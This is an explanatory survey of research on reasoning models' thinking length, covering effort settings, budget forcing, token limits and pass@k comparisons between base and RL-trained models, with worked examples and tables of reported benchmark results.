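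| Length of answer | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9% |
| 4,000–8,000 | 159 | 58.5% |
| 8,000–12,000 | 198 | 51.0% |
| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% |

This model scored 27 points lower when it thought longer, but problem difficulty confounds the comparison. The model wrote most on the hardest problems, which it would most often get wrong at any length. *GIM* also found that token use grew roughly exponentially with question difficulty in essentially every model it tested.

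An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that long thinking raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% on easy questions and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, and that the model usually saves its long thinking for the hard ones:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 90 answers, 80% right | 10 answers, 90% right |
| 100 hard questions | 10 answers, 20% right | 90 answers, 40% right |
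| All questions | 74% right | 45% right |

Longer thinking helps on both kinds of question, yet the long answers look 29 points worse.

Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't solve the problem. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions to make a reasoning model, s1-32B, and then varied its thinking time. In one test, they resampled answers to AIME problems until every answer fell below a length limit, which took an average of 655 tries for the tightest limit. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit, with an average slope of −35 on their scale. In the other test, they let the model start normally and cut off its thinking at the limit. Accuracy rose with the limit, with a slope of +15. They suspect that short attempts tend to be the ones that started on the right track, while long attempts often contain a mistake and the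 backtracking that followed. Selecting short answers would therefore favor attempts that started well, while cutting answers off avoids this bias because the researcher sets the limit before anyone knows how the attempt will go.

### How a model learns an effort setting

The intervention most users know is the effort setting, and developers have to train a model to respond to it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. A line at the start of the prompt gives an effort level b between 1 and 100. During RL training, the model attempts each problem several times at each of a few effort levels, and every attempt loses some reward for its length:

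length penalty = the smaller of C_max and k(b) × ℓ / L_norm

k(b) = k0 × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is the maximum deduction per attempt. The factor k(b) scales the penalty on tokens. It starts at k0 for the lowest effort level, b_min, and is divided by about 2.7 each time effort increases by τ. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same problem and effort level, so a long high-effort answer is never compared with a short low-effort one.

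If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token of thinking carries a penalty, more thinking is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the added penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty per 1,000 tokens is 0.02 at low effort and 0.005 at high effort. At low effort, the model then does best to stop once another 1,000 tokens would add less than 2 percentage points to its chance of being right, and at high effort, once they would add less than half a point. An effort setting therefore fixes the penalty per token, while the number of tokens still depends on the question. Some developers deliberately make length depend more on difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty on correct answers by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts carries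 a tenth of the penalty of one it always solves.

The size of the length penalty must be chosen carefully. *e1* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model trained with a small penalty had the same token use and accuracy whatever effort number the prompt gave. A penalty ten times as large made the model respond to the number, but only within a narrow range, and its answers shrank to under 2,000 tokens on every dataset.

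For DeepSeek's model, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Effort levels of 60 to 80 achieved most of this gain with less than half the tokens of the maximum setting. On long tasks with tools, the last step to 100 made the model's work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved the results only marginally.

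### Effort levels as separate test-takers

*GIM* offers the broadest comparison of effort levels, with 11 models at 35 combinations of model and level. It treats each combination as a test-taker and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together:

y = a × (θ − b) + γ + random error

In this formula, y is the score on one question in log-odds, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty (b stood for the effort level above), a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and γ is the leniency of the AI judge that marked the answer. A model answers the same bank of questions at every effort level, so differences in question difficulty can't produce the gaps between effort levels.

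The method also corrects for failed runs, which particularly affect high settings. Longer runs more often time out or return nothing, and a plain average counts these failures as wrong answers. At its highest setting, GPT-5.4 failed this way 2.3% of the time, enough to push its average below that of the next setting down. *GIM* treats the failures as missing data, which puts the two settings back in the expected order.

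Going from low to high effort raised θ, measured in logits (the units of log-odds), by 0.62 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 0.65 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 0.74 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.88 for a small Gemini 3.1 model and 0.92 for Claude 4.6 Opus. On a question with a = 1 where a model would score 50% at low effort, a gain of 0.62 would raise the score to 65% and a gain of 0.92 would raise it to about 71%. The whole leaderboard spans roughly 3 logits, so these gains cover a fifth to nearly a third of the distance between the worst and best entries. The gain had almost vanished at the top, where GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from its last step. Gains also varied by subject, with the step from low to medium effort adding 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems but 0.17 on problems about following constraints.

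These are sound estimates of how much a user gains by changing the setting, but less reliable estimates of the effect of time alone. RL training rewards the model separately at each effort level, so the model can learn to work differently at each one, perhaps checking its answer only at high effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that on long tasks the effort setting controls how much the model explores and verifies.

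An experiment in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to equate effort with token counts. Players are given four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. They try buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then name the 90% button. Guiomar and colleagues computed the best possible play exactly and used it to separate how much of each player's shortfall came from choosing uninformative buttons (sampling) and how much from drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence collected (inference).

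Across eight models, switching from low to high effort cut the inference shortfall by 10.9 percentage points but the sampling shortfall by only 3.0. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, high-effort sampling used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens and the final decision about 2,000 to 5,000, so the phase that received more tokens improved less. Sampling still had room to improve, since every model sampled worse than the human players did. The comparison is loose because the token counts come from one model and the gains are averaged over eight, but it is evidence against treating tokens as interchangeable units of thinking. A thousand tokens may help a model much more when it is weighing evidence than when it is deciding what to look at next.

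### Limits that are too high or too low

A token limit affects only the answers that would otherwise have exceeded it, even though it seems like a more direct control because it applies to the token count itself.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran into this on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They tested models with no reasoning, with a low limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens and with a medium limit of 8,192. For two models, their logs confirmed that "no reasoning" really meant none:

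| | No reasoning | Low limit | Medium limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 70.2% |

(The check was necessary. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of questions when asked for no reasoning, so Preet and colleagues left it out of this comparison.)

The paper describes the result as one large step followed by a plateau. That fits GPT-5.4, which gained 12.2 points when reasoning was turned on and another 0.6 when the thinking limit was raised eightfold. It doesn't fit Claude Sonnet 4, which used an average of 406 tokens per question under the low limit without any gain and improved only when the limit was raised.

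The plateau is also weaker evidence against long thinking than it seems. Under the medium limit, the models used on average between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens a question, or 7% to 20% of what they were allowed. Raising the limit eightfold added only 342 to 788 tokens. So the experiment shows that models stop early on multiple-choice questions, but not how they would do if they thought eight times as long.

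GPT-5.4's total gain of 12.7 points is the difference between some written working and none, because without reasoning the prompt asked only for the answer letter. Preet and colleagues also asked eight models that have no reasoning mode to think step by step, and the models' average score rose from 48.3% to 52.7%. This is limited evidence on the score that is usually missing, and it shows non-reasoning models gaining some accuracy from extra tokens with no new training.

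Low limits have the opposite problem. The score mostly reflects whether the model finished, as in Yang's physics derivations. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME under a series of hard token limits. It finished none of its answers at 4,000 tokens, 5% at 8,000, a third at 16,000 and two thirds at 32,000.

### Cutting the thinking short

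Muennighoff and colleagues' remedy, called budget forcing, is to make the model answer with whatever it has. When the thinking reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it, sometimes followed by a cue such as "Final Answer:", and the model has to commit itself. (Simply telling s1-32B how many tokens to use worked badly. It kept to the stated limit in two of five test runs. When they limited it to a number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.)

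When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced Qwen3.5-4B to answer at 4,000 tokens instead of simply cutting it off, its score rose by 8.9 points on the AIME, 14.5 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond. Under the hard limit it had failed to finish 96% of its GPQA answers, so its score there must have risen from at most 4% to near 60%, well above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The unfinished reasoning evidently contained many of the answers already, but on a curve drawn with a hard limit, all those points would have looked like gains from longer thinking.

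*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* warns that early cut-offs alone can make accuracy rise with the token limit, and this applies to budget forcing too. Even two Qwen2.5 models with no training on long reasoning produced such curves, and they began to lose right answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below the length they needed. The wordier s1-32B could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output, apparently because it often reached the answer early and then went over it again. The steepness of a forced curve therefore depends partly on how much padding a model writes, and a flat curve can mean that the model writes a lot of it.

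### Making a model continue

Budget forcing can also lengthen a model's thinking. When the model is about to stop, the software suppresses the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model re-examine its work. In Muennighoff and colleagues' best-known result, this raised s1-32B's score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Further repetitions brought no more improvement.

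Later tests were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple* added "Wait" twice to the answers of four other models. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 77.8% before and after, and about 98% or 99% of its answers stayed the same after each addition. Qwen2.5-72B improved the most, from 15.6% to 18.9%. When answers changed, they sometimes switched back and forth between right and wrong.

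Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of forcing to hold a model to a budget, from 500 tokens up to 16,000. On 60 AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model scored as follows:

| Forced budget | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

They call the decline after 12,000 tokens overthinking. On the AIME, the decline was only 0.9 points, or about half of one problem. The fall on GPQA Diamond was larger, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five of 198 questions. The diminishing returns are much clearer than the decline, because the first 7,500 extra tokens added nearly 26 points on the AIME and the next 4,000 added 2.

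Zhou and colleagues also tracked answers that changed from one budget to the next. In 54 of 80 cases where a right answer became wrong, they judged that the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then rejected it as an overcount and answered 198. Their totals are harder to use because they don't fit the stated definition. The paper defines the count at each budget as all changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the count should shrink as the starting budget rises. Yet the number of right answers turned wrong grows from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where it should be zero.

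The best thinking budget increases with problem difficulty. On MATH-500, whose problems are rated by difficulty, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A single forced budget therefore gives easy problems too much time and hard ones too little, so the peak near 12,000 tokens is specific to the mix of questions. A model that chooses how long to think can avoid some of this waste.

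Zhou and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that preventing a model from stopping can spoil right answers. As a check, they show that accuracy also falls with length among answers the model wrote freely, from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000. This is weak evidence that models overthink when nobody forces them to continue, because it again compares different problems, and harder problems would produce the same decline without any overthinking.

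### Leaving the thinking block empty

Many reasoning models write their thinking in a marked block and then write a solution for the user. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled this block in advance with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then went straight to its solution. They called this method NoThinking, although the model could still reason while writing out the steps of its solution.

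With no limit on length, NoThinking used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as ordinary thinking. It did equally well on two theorem-proving benchmarks but fell behind on the other five when each model had one attempt. Ma and colleagues then gave both methods similar token budgets on those five, using budget forcing so that neither lost points for failing to finish. NoThinking scored 51.3% with 700 tokens on the AMC 2023, a mathematics contest easier than the AIME, while ordinary thinking scored 28.9%.

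NoThinking was generally ahead at budgets below about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500, ordinary thinking was ahead on pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right. For k of 2 or more, NoThinking still led on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. On LiveCodeBench, however, ordinary thinking was ahead on pass@1 even at small budgets, probably because the empty block did little to shorten the answers there.

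At 700 tokens, the same model has two scores 22 points apart. A model cut off early in its thinking block was probably still exploring and had no finished solution, whereas a model that skips the block spends the same tokens on a direct attempt. The performance curve S(m, t) therefore needs a third argument for how the model came to stop at t tokens.

### How well a model could do with less time

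This ambiguity directly affects how a gain is divided. If an evaluator's method makes S(B, tA) too low by some number of points, that many points move from training's share to thinking's in the model-first order. On the AMC, cutting the thinking off rather than skipping it would have moved 22 points.

The error can be large even with the better methods, because short thinking may be unlike anything the model practised in training. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B further with RL under a 4,000-token limit, scoring unfinished answers as zero. At that limit, the retrained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original on the AIME, while budget forcing raised the original's score by only 8.9 points. Some of the difference could be better reasoning, but the retrained model scored 30.2 points lower than the original when both were allowed 64,000 tokens. Much of the improvement at 4,000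 tokens seems to have come from learning to fit its reasoning within the limit, which the original had never needed to do.

Long budgets have the same problem. With the 64,000-token limit, the newly trained version averaged 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original, so raising the new version's limit further would have changed almost nothing. Adding "Wait" up to four times made its output longer but didn't change its AIME score, and raised its GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores by only 2.7 and 5.0 points. A model's performance at both short and long budgets thus depends on the lengths it was trained on, and evaluators can't fill in the missing parts of its performance curve just by changing the limit.

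To estimate S(B, tA), an evaluator can at least try several methods, such as a low effort setting, budget forcing and an empty thinking block, and keep the best score achieved with at most tA tokens. Apart from chance variation, each score is a lower bound on how well the model could do with that much thinking, so using the highest one least overstates the share of the gain that comes from longer thinking.

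## What reinforcement learning adds, tested on open models

For the Claude pair, outsiders had to guess which model was the base. Many developers of open-weight models remove that doubt by publishing both the model that RL training started from and the model it produced. Some researchers use these pairs to test whether the base model can match the trained model when given many more tries at each problem. Others study what changes during training, especially the length of the answers.

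### Counting a success in any of k tries

The usual score for the first kind of experiment is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers (at least k of them), count the c right ones, and calculate how often a random pick of k answers would include a right one:

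pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. If 2 of 10 answers are right, there are 120 ways to pick three answers, and 56 of them include no right answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

That average can favour different models at different k. Suppose a benchmark has just two problems, which the models solve at these invented rates:

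| | Easier problem | Harder problem | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 52% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one try, the trained model does nearly three times as well as the base model. With seven or more tries, the base model does better, because it occasionally solves the harder problem and the trained model never does.

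### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross like this on every mathematics benchmark they tried. They compared Qwen and Llama base models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions that had also been trained with RL on mathematics problems. Both could use up to 16,384 tokens an answer, and on some benchmarks they had 1,024 tries at each problem. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up and went ahead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries, in one case leading by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

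They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training, testing it on 821 olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on:

| RL training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that more training narrows the range of problems it can solve. Some of that narrowing may come from the small training set, which had only 2,000 problems, rather than from RL itself. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on unseen problems rose by 15 points while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps added 3 points to pass@1 on the unseen problems but 16 points on the training problems, which looks like overfitting.

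RL might struggle to extend a model's reach because it depends on right answers the model can already produce. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers a problem several times, and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average and weakens those below it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when no answer in the group is right, there is nothing to strengthen, and this happens with problems at the edge of the model's ability. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries has a 15% chance of producing a right answer in a group of 8 and a 48% chance in a group of 32. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained one.

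### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 such problems on GSM8K and, leaving out one unclear case, to 5 of 6 on the AIME. They also found the same crossing in programming, where an answer is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

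Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think lucky answers matter much more than this. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a try only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used a small reasoning model to judge the chains of thought and checked its reliability by hand. They applied the measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained model that Yue and colleagues had also tested. Its base model overtook it on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024.

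Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding only the final answer improves the reasoning. Suppose a share p of attempts reason correctly, and that these reach the right answer with probability α, while attempts with flawed reasoning reach it with probability β. Relative to the group's average, and in units of the rewards' standard deviation σ, the expected score is:

- for correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
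- for flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore strengthens correct reasoning whenever correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But the proof assumes that each group contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to problems the base model never solves. The proof is also consistent with the view that RL only makes existing reasoning more frequent, so the measured curves are stronger evidence against that view.

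Those curves depend on how strict the judge is. Yue and colleagues print two base-model answers as examples of correct reasoning. One solves a problem about townspeople who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy hearts. The model adds the four groups up to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A strict judge would fail this solution even though its method is sound. If base models make many such errors, they will score much lower on CoT-Pass@K than on pass@k, even if they can find every method the trained model can.

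### Whether longer training extends a model's reach

Another reply is that 450 steps of RL are too few. The 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. It reports improvement on tasks that the base model fails even with many samples, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*.

Yang tested a successor, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps under an 8,000-token limit, along with 19 other released models. The base models were already reasoning models, which may have left RL less to add. At the 8,000-token limit, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. Across the physics set and MATH-500, it reliably solved only three problems that its base model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite finishing each one.

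Yang compared each of the study's 18 smaller trained models with its base model on 300 physics problems, for 5,400 comparisons in all. In 128 of them, the trained model solved a problem that its base model finished and got wrong in all eight tries. The reverse happened 153 times. Many of these one-sided wins were luck. Yang followed up 121 of the trained models' wins, and the base model solved 87 of those problems when given 56 more tries. In all, Yang examined 144 wins by trained models and judged that five, including two by ProRL v2, reflected real physics that the base model had missed in every sample.

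This is good evidence that new abilities were rare in these models, but they were rare partly because of the definition. A problem counts as beyond the base model's reach only if all eight attempts failed and none ran out of tokens. If Yang had counted the problems excluded by the token limit as unsolved, ProRL v2's net gain from newly solved problems would have been 6.7 points. With 64,000 tokens, the base models that often hit the limit later solved fewer than half of these problems, so some of that gain may be real.

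*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to RL. In controlled runs, it divides a fixed training budget between RL and mid-training, a further round of training before RL. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, pass@128 was highest when the whole budget went to RL, as long as the budget was at least 8.4 billion tokens. An advantage at 128 tries would be surprising if RL only made existing solutions more frequent.

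### What more tries are worth without a checker

At large k, a base model's lead in pass@k overstates what most people could get out of the model, because pass@k assumes a perfect checker that picks out the right answer. A programmer with a complete set of tests has something close to that, but someone asking for a diagnosis or a legal argument usually doesn't. If a user gives the base model 100 tries at the harder problem in the invented example, about two answers will be right, and they are of no use unless the user can tell them from the 98 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer is unlikely to find them. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to assess its practical value.

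RL needs a checker too, but only during training. Afterwards, the user gets much of the benefit in a single answer. Sun and colleagues try to measure how many tries this is worth. They sampled from Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version on MATH-500 with 24 different methods, using the same method for both models in each comparison. With up to four tries each, the base model never matched the trained model. With eight tries it did so under two of the methods, and with 16 under 13 of them. They then fitted a rule for the number of base-model tries that equal a given number from the trained model:

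N_base ≈ α × N_RL^β

If β is 1, each try from the trained model is worth a fixed number of tries from the base model. On MATH-500, β was below 1, so the advantage per try shrank as the number of tries grew. With the invented values α = 4 and β = 0.7, one trained try is worth four base tries, but 16 are worth only 28. On GPQA and a test of following instructions, β was close to 1. When Sun and colleagues used the rule to predict the trained Qwen2.5-7B's scores, the average error was 3.4 points. They interpret much of RL's gain as more efficient sampling, at least for this training recipe, but they tested only up to 16 tries.

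These experiments compare models by number of tries, but separating the effect of training from that of longer thinking requires equal numbers of tokens. Sun and colleagues match the number of samples, and Yang gives each answer the same length limit, so neither matches total tokens. The difference could be large and could favor either model. If RL makes answers ten times as long, the base model should get ten tries for each of the trained model's. RL under a tight length limit can instead make answers shorter. In the training runs by Zavidnyi and colleagues discussed below, one answer from the original model used as many tokens as four from a trained one.

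### Why answers grow longer during training

The best-known example of lengthening is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during RL while its accuracy rose. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that part of this growth is an artefact of the training objective, rather than a sign that the model had learned that thinking for longer helps.

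The argument, which Zavidnyi and colleagues also summarize, is that GRPO can push a model towards longer wrong answers even when the extra length doesn't help. GRPO divides an answer's reward or penalty by the number of tokens in the answer. A penalty of 1 is therefore 0.001 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 for one of 10,000. Among right answers, shorter ones get a larger reward per token. The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed number instead.

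If this is right, a chart of accuracy against average response length during training overstates how many tokens the improvement needed, because some of those tokens are padding on wrong answers.

In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues recovered much of the gap between base and reasoning models without changing the base model's weights. They steered the base model, adjusting its internal activations as it wrote to encourage behaviours such as checking a step. This suggests that the base model already had many of the necessary skills and that RL largely taught it when to use them. But the timing of the steering came from a trained reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have made the same gains on its own.

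Yang reached a similar conclusion from written solutions. Yang selected problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight tries and the trained model solved more often. A language model identified the step that decided each success, and a second pass found all 26 of these steps in the base model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the base model's wrong attempts included the step but didn't carry it through.

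### Training runs that report score and length together

Zavidnyi and colleagues trained small open models under several token limits in 2026, published the results, and reported both accuracy and answer length. Besides the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained under a 4,000-token limit, they made one with an 8,000-token limit, and in two further versions they replaced RL with imitation of the model's own correct solutions. All the solutions in those two versions were about 4,000 tokens long or less. One set had ended naturally, and the other came from longer attempts that the researchers had cut off and forced to answer. The table shows accuracy on 60 AIME problems:

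| Token limit in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After RL with an 8,000-token limit | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| After imitating naturally short solutions | 0.3% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| After imitating cut-off solutions | 7.1% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

After RL, the model scored 41 points higher at its training limit but 22 points lower at the longest limit. The version that imitated naturally short solutions kept its ability to use long thinking, so short examples alone didn't cause the loss. Its lead over the starting model at 64,000 tokens is within the margin of error. The version that imitated cut-off solutions lost nearly half of its long-limit score. The loss apparently depended on whether the examples taught the model to stop before it had finished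 reasoning.

Other changes to the training support the same conclusion. RL on the easier GSM8K problems, where few attempts hit the limit, lowered the model's score by only 7 points at 64,000 tokens, but raised it by only 12 at 8,000. Switching to Dr. GRPO barely changed the score at 64,000 tokens, which was 55.6% instead of 56.5%. That rules out the length artefact as the main cause of the shortening in these runs, but doesn't test whether the artefact lengthens answers when the limit is generous.

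On two benchmarks, RL greatly reduced the amount of thinking with little loss of accuracy. With a 64,000-token limit, the RL-trained model used 22% as many tokens as the starting model on LiveCodeBench and scored 1 point lower. On GPQA Diamond, it used 41% as many and scored 2 points lower. A comparison of top scores would not show this benefit.

### Thinking beyond the lengths seen in training

These results fit a distinction that Tillman (2026) draws in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought. Some models improve with more thinking only up to the largest amount they used on a task in training. Others keep improving beyond that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

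One unusually long training task shouldn't decide where that boundary lies. Tillman therefore sets it at N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N make up 99% of the total training compute. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which its score stops rising. The slope compares the improvement beyond N with what the trend below N predicts:

slope = [actual score − f(N)] / [f(x) − f(N)]

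Here f is the curve fitted below N, and x is the larger amount of compute. Suppose a model scores 50% at N = 100,000 tokens and the curve predicts 60% at a million. If the model scores 57% there, the slope is 0.7.

The RL-trained model in the table stopped improving between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, so its ceiling was at most about 2. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were probably limited in this way, and that laboratories began to get past the limit only in the last twelve months, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how much compute each task used in training. The later models in McFadyen and colleagues' tests kept improving over millions of tokens, which could be due to compute extrapolation or to training on tasks of that length.

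### What the interaction measures

The AIME results from Zavidnyi and colleagues include all four scores needed to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, even the starting model's score with long thinking. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens increased the starting model's score by 70 points, from 9.2 to 78.8, but the score of the version trained under the 8,000-token limit by only 6, from 50.4 to 56.5. The interaction, the part of the change that depends on combining training with longer thinking, was (56.5 − 50.4) − (78.8 − 9.2), or about −64 points. It was negative because the training had taught the model to manage without long thinking.

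Models trained with high token limits show the opposite. Yang found that QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the longer limits used in their training. Training helped only at the longer limits, which is a positive interaction between training and token limit.

Using long thinking well is therefore partly a trained skill, and the interaction measures how much a particular round of training strengthened or weakened it. Qwen3.5-4B was already a reasoning model before these experiments, so the 70 points it gained from a higher limit also depended partly on its earlier training.

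## Comparing successive reasoning models at equal token budgets

Controlled training runs on small open models show what one round of RL does. With commercial models, outsiders mostly see a new reasoning model replace an older one and score higher. The missing score S(A, tB) is less of a problem in this case, because the older model also thinks at length and can use thousands of tokens when the limit permits. Evaluators can compare the two models' performance curves at the same budget. The budget can be set in tokens, money or time, and the choice sometimes changes which model scores higher.

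### o1-mini and o3-mini

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, compared two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini (September 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025), on 4,428 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. In each field of mathematics, GPT-4o, included for reference, solved between 20% and 30% of the problems, o1-mini solved 40% to 60%, and o3-mini at medium effort solved more than 50%.

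The newer model solved more problems without thinking longer. Both models had a limit of 25,000 tokens, and the spread of their reasoning lengths was very similar over all problems and almost identical over the problems they got right. The match on correctly solved problems is stronger evidence than it looks, because the additional problems the newer model solved were probably harder and needed more tokens, which should have made its right answers longer on average.

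When tA and tB are equal, both orders of splitting a gain give the same result. The change of model accounts for the whole gain, and the longer-thinking and interaction terms are zero. But that change covers everything OpenAI altered between the two releases, which may include the base model and its size as well as the RL.

Raising o3-mini from medium to high effort added only about 4 points but more than doubled its token use. The model used extra tokens on all the problems, including those it could already solve at medium effort. Ballon and colleagues raised the limit to 100,000 tokens for the high-effort run, and some problems took more than 50,000.

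They also tested whether long answers were less accurate once they had allowed for difficulty and subject:

log-odds of a right answer = β0 + β1 × tokens + difficulty tier + field

Each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. These correlations compare answers of different lengths, so they have the weakness discussed earlier. The paper uses only four difficulty tiers, each covering a quarter of the problems, and a model may well reason longest on the hardest problems within a tier. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason more on problems they can't solve.

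Accuracy falls less per 1,000 tokens at high effort than at medium effort mostly because the model uses more tokens. If it uses 2.4 times as many on every problem, the fall per 1,000 tokens shrinks by the same factor, which matches the change from 1.96 at medium effort to 0.81 at high effort. Token use doesn't explain why o3-mini at medium effort has a flatter slope than o1-mini, since the two used about the same number of tokens. That flatter slope means o3-mini's lead was larger on problems that took a lot of thinking.

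### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

In June 2026, Brown argued for performance curves using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as his example. The two models look nearly equal when each is run at its maximum, but GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead when both use the same number of tokens.

In OpenAI's April 2026 announcement, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 on ten benchmarks by 0.9 to 8.3 points, with a median of about 3. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports results on the firm's own index of ten evaluations, where GPT-5.5 scored 60 at its highest effort setting and GPT-5.4 scored 57. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens.

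GPT-5.5 gained 3 points while using fewer thinking tokens, so longer thinking can't explain the gain. In the model-first order, training's share is at least 3 points and thinking's share is zero or negative, unless extra tokens would lower GPT-5.5's score. The headline gain therefore understates how far the curve rose, whereas it overstated the rise between GPT-4o and o1.

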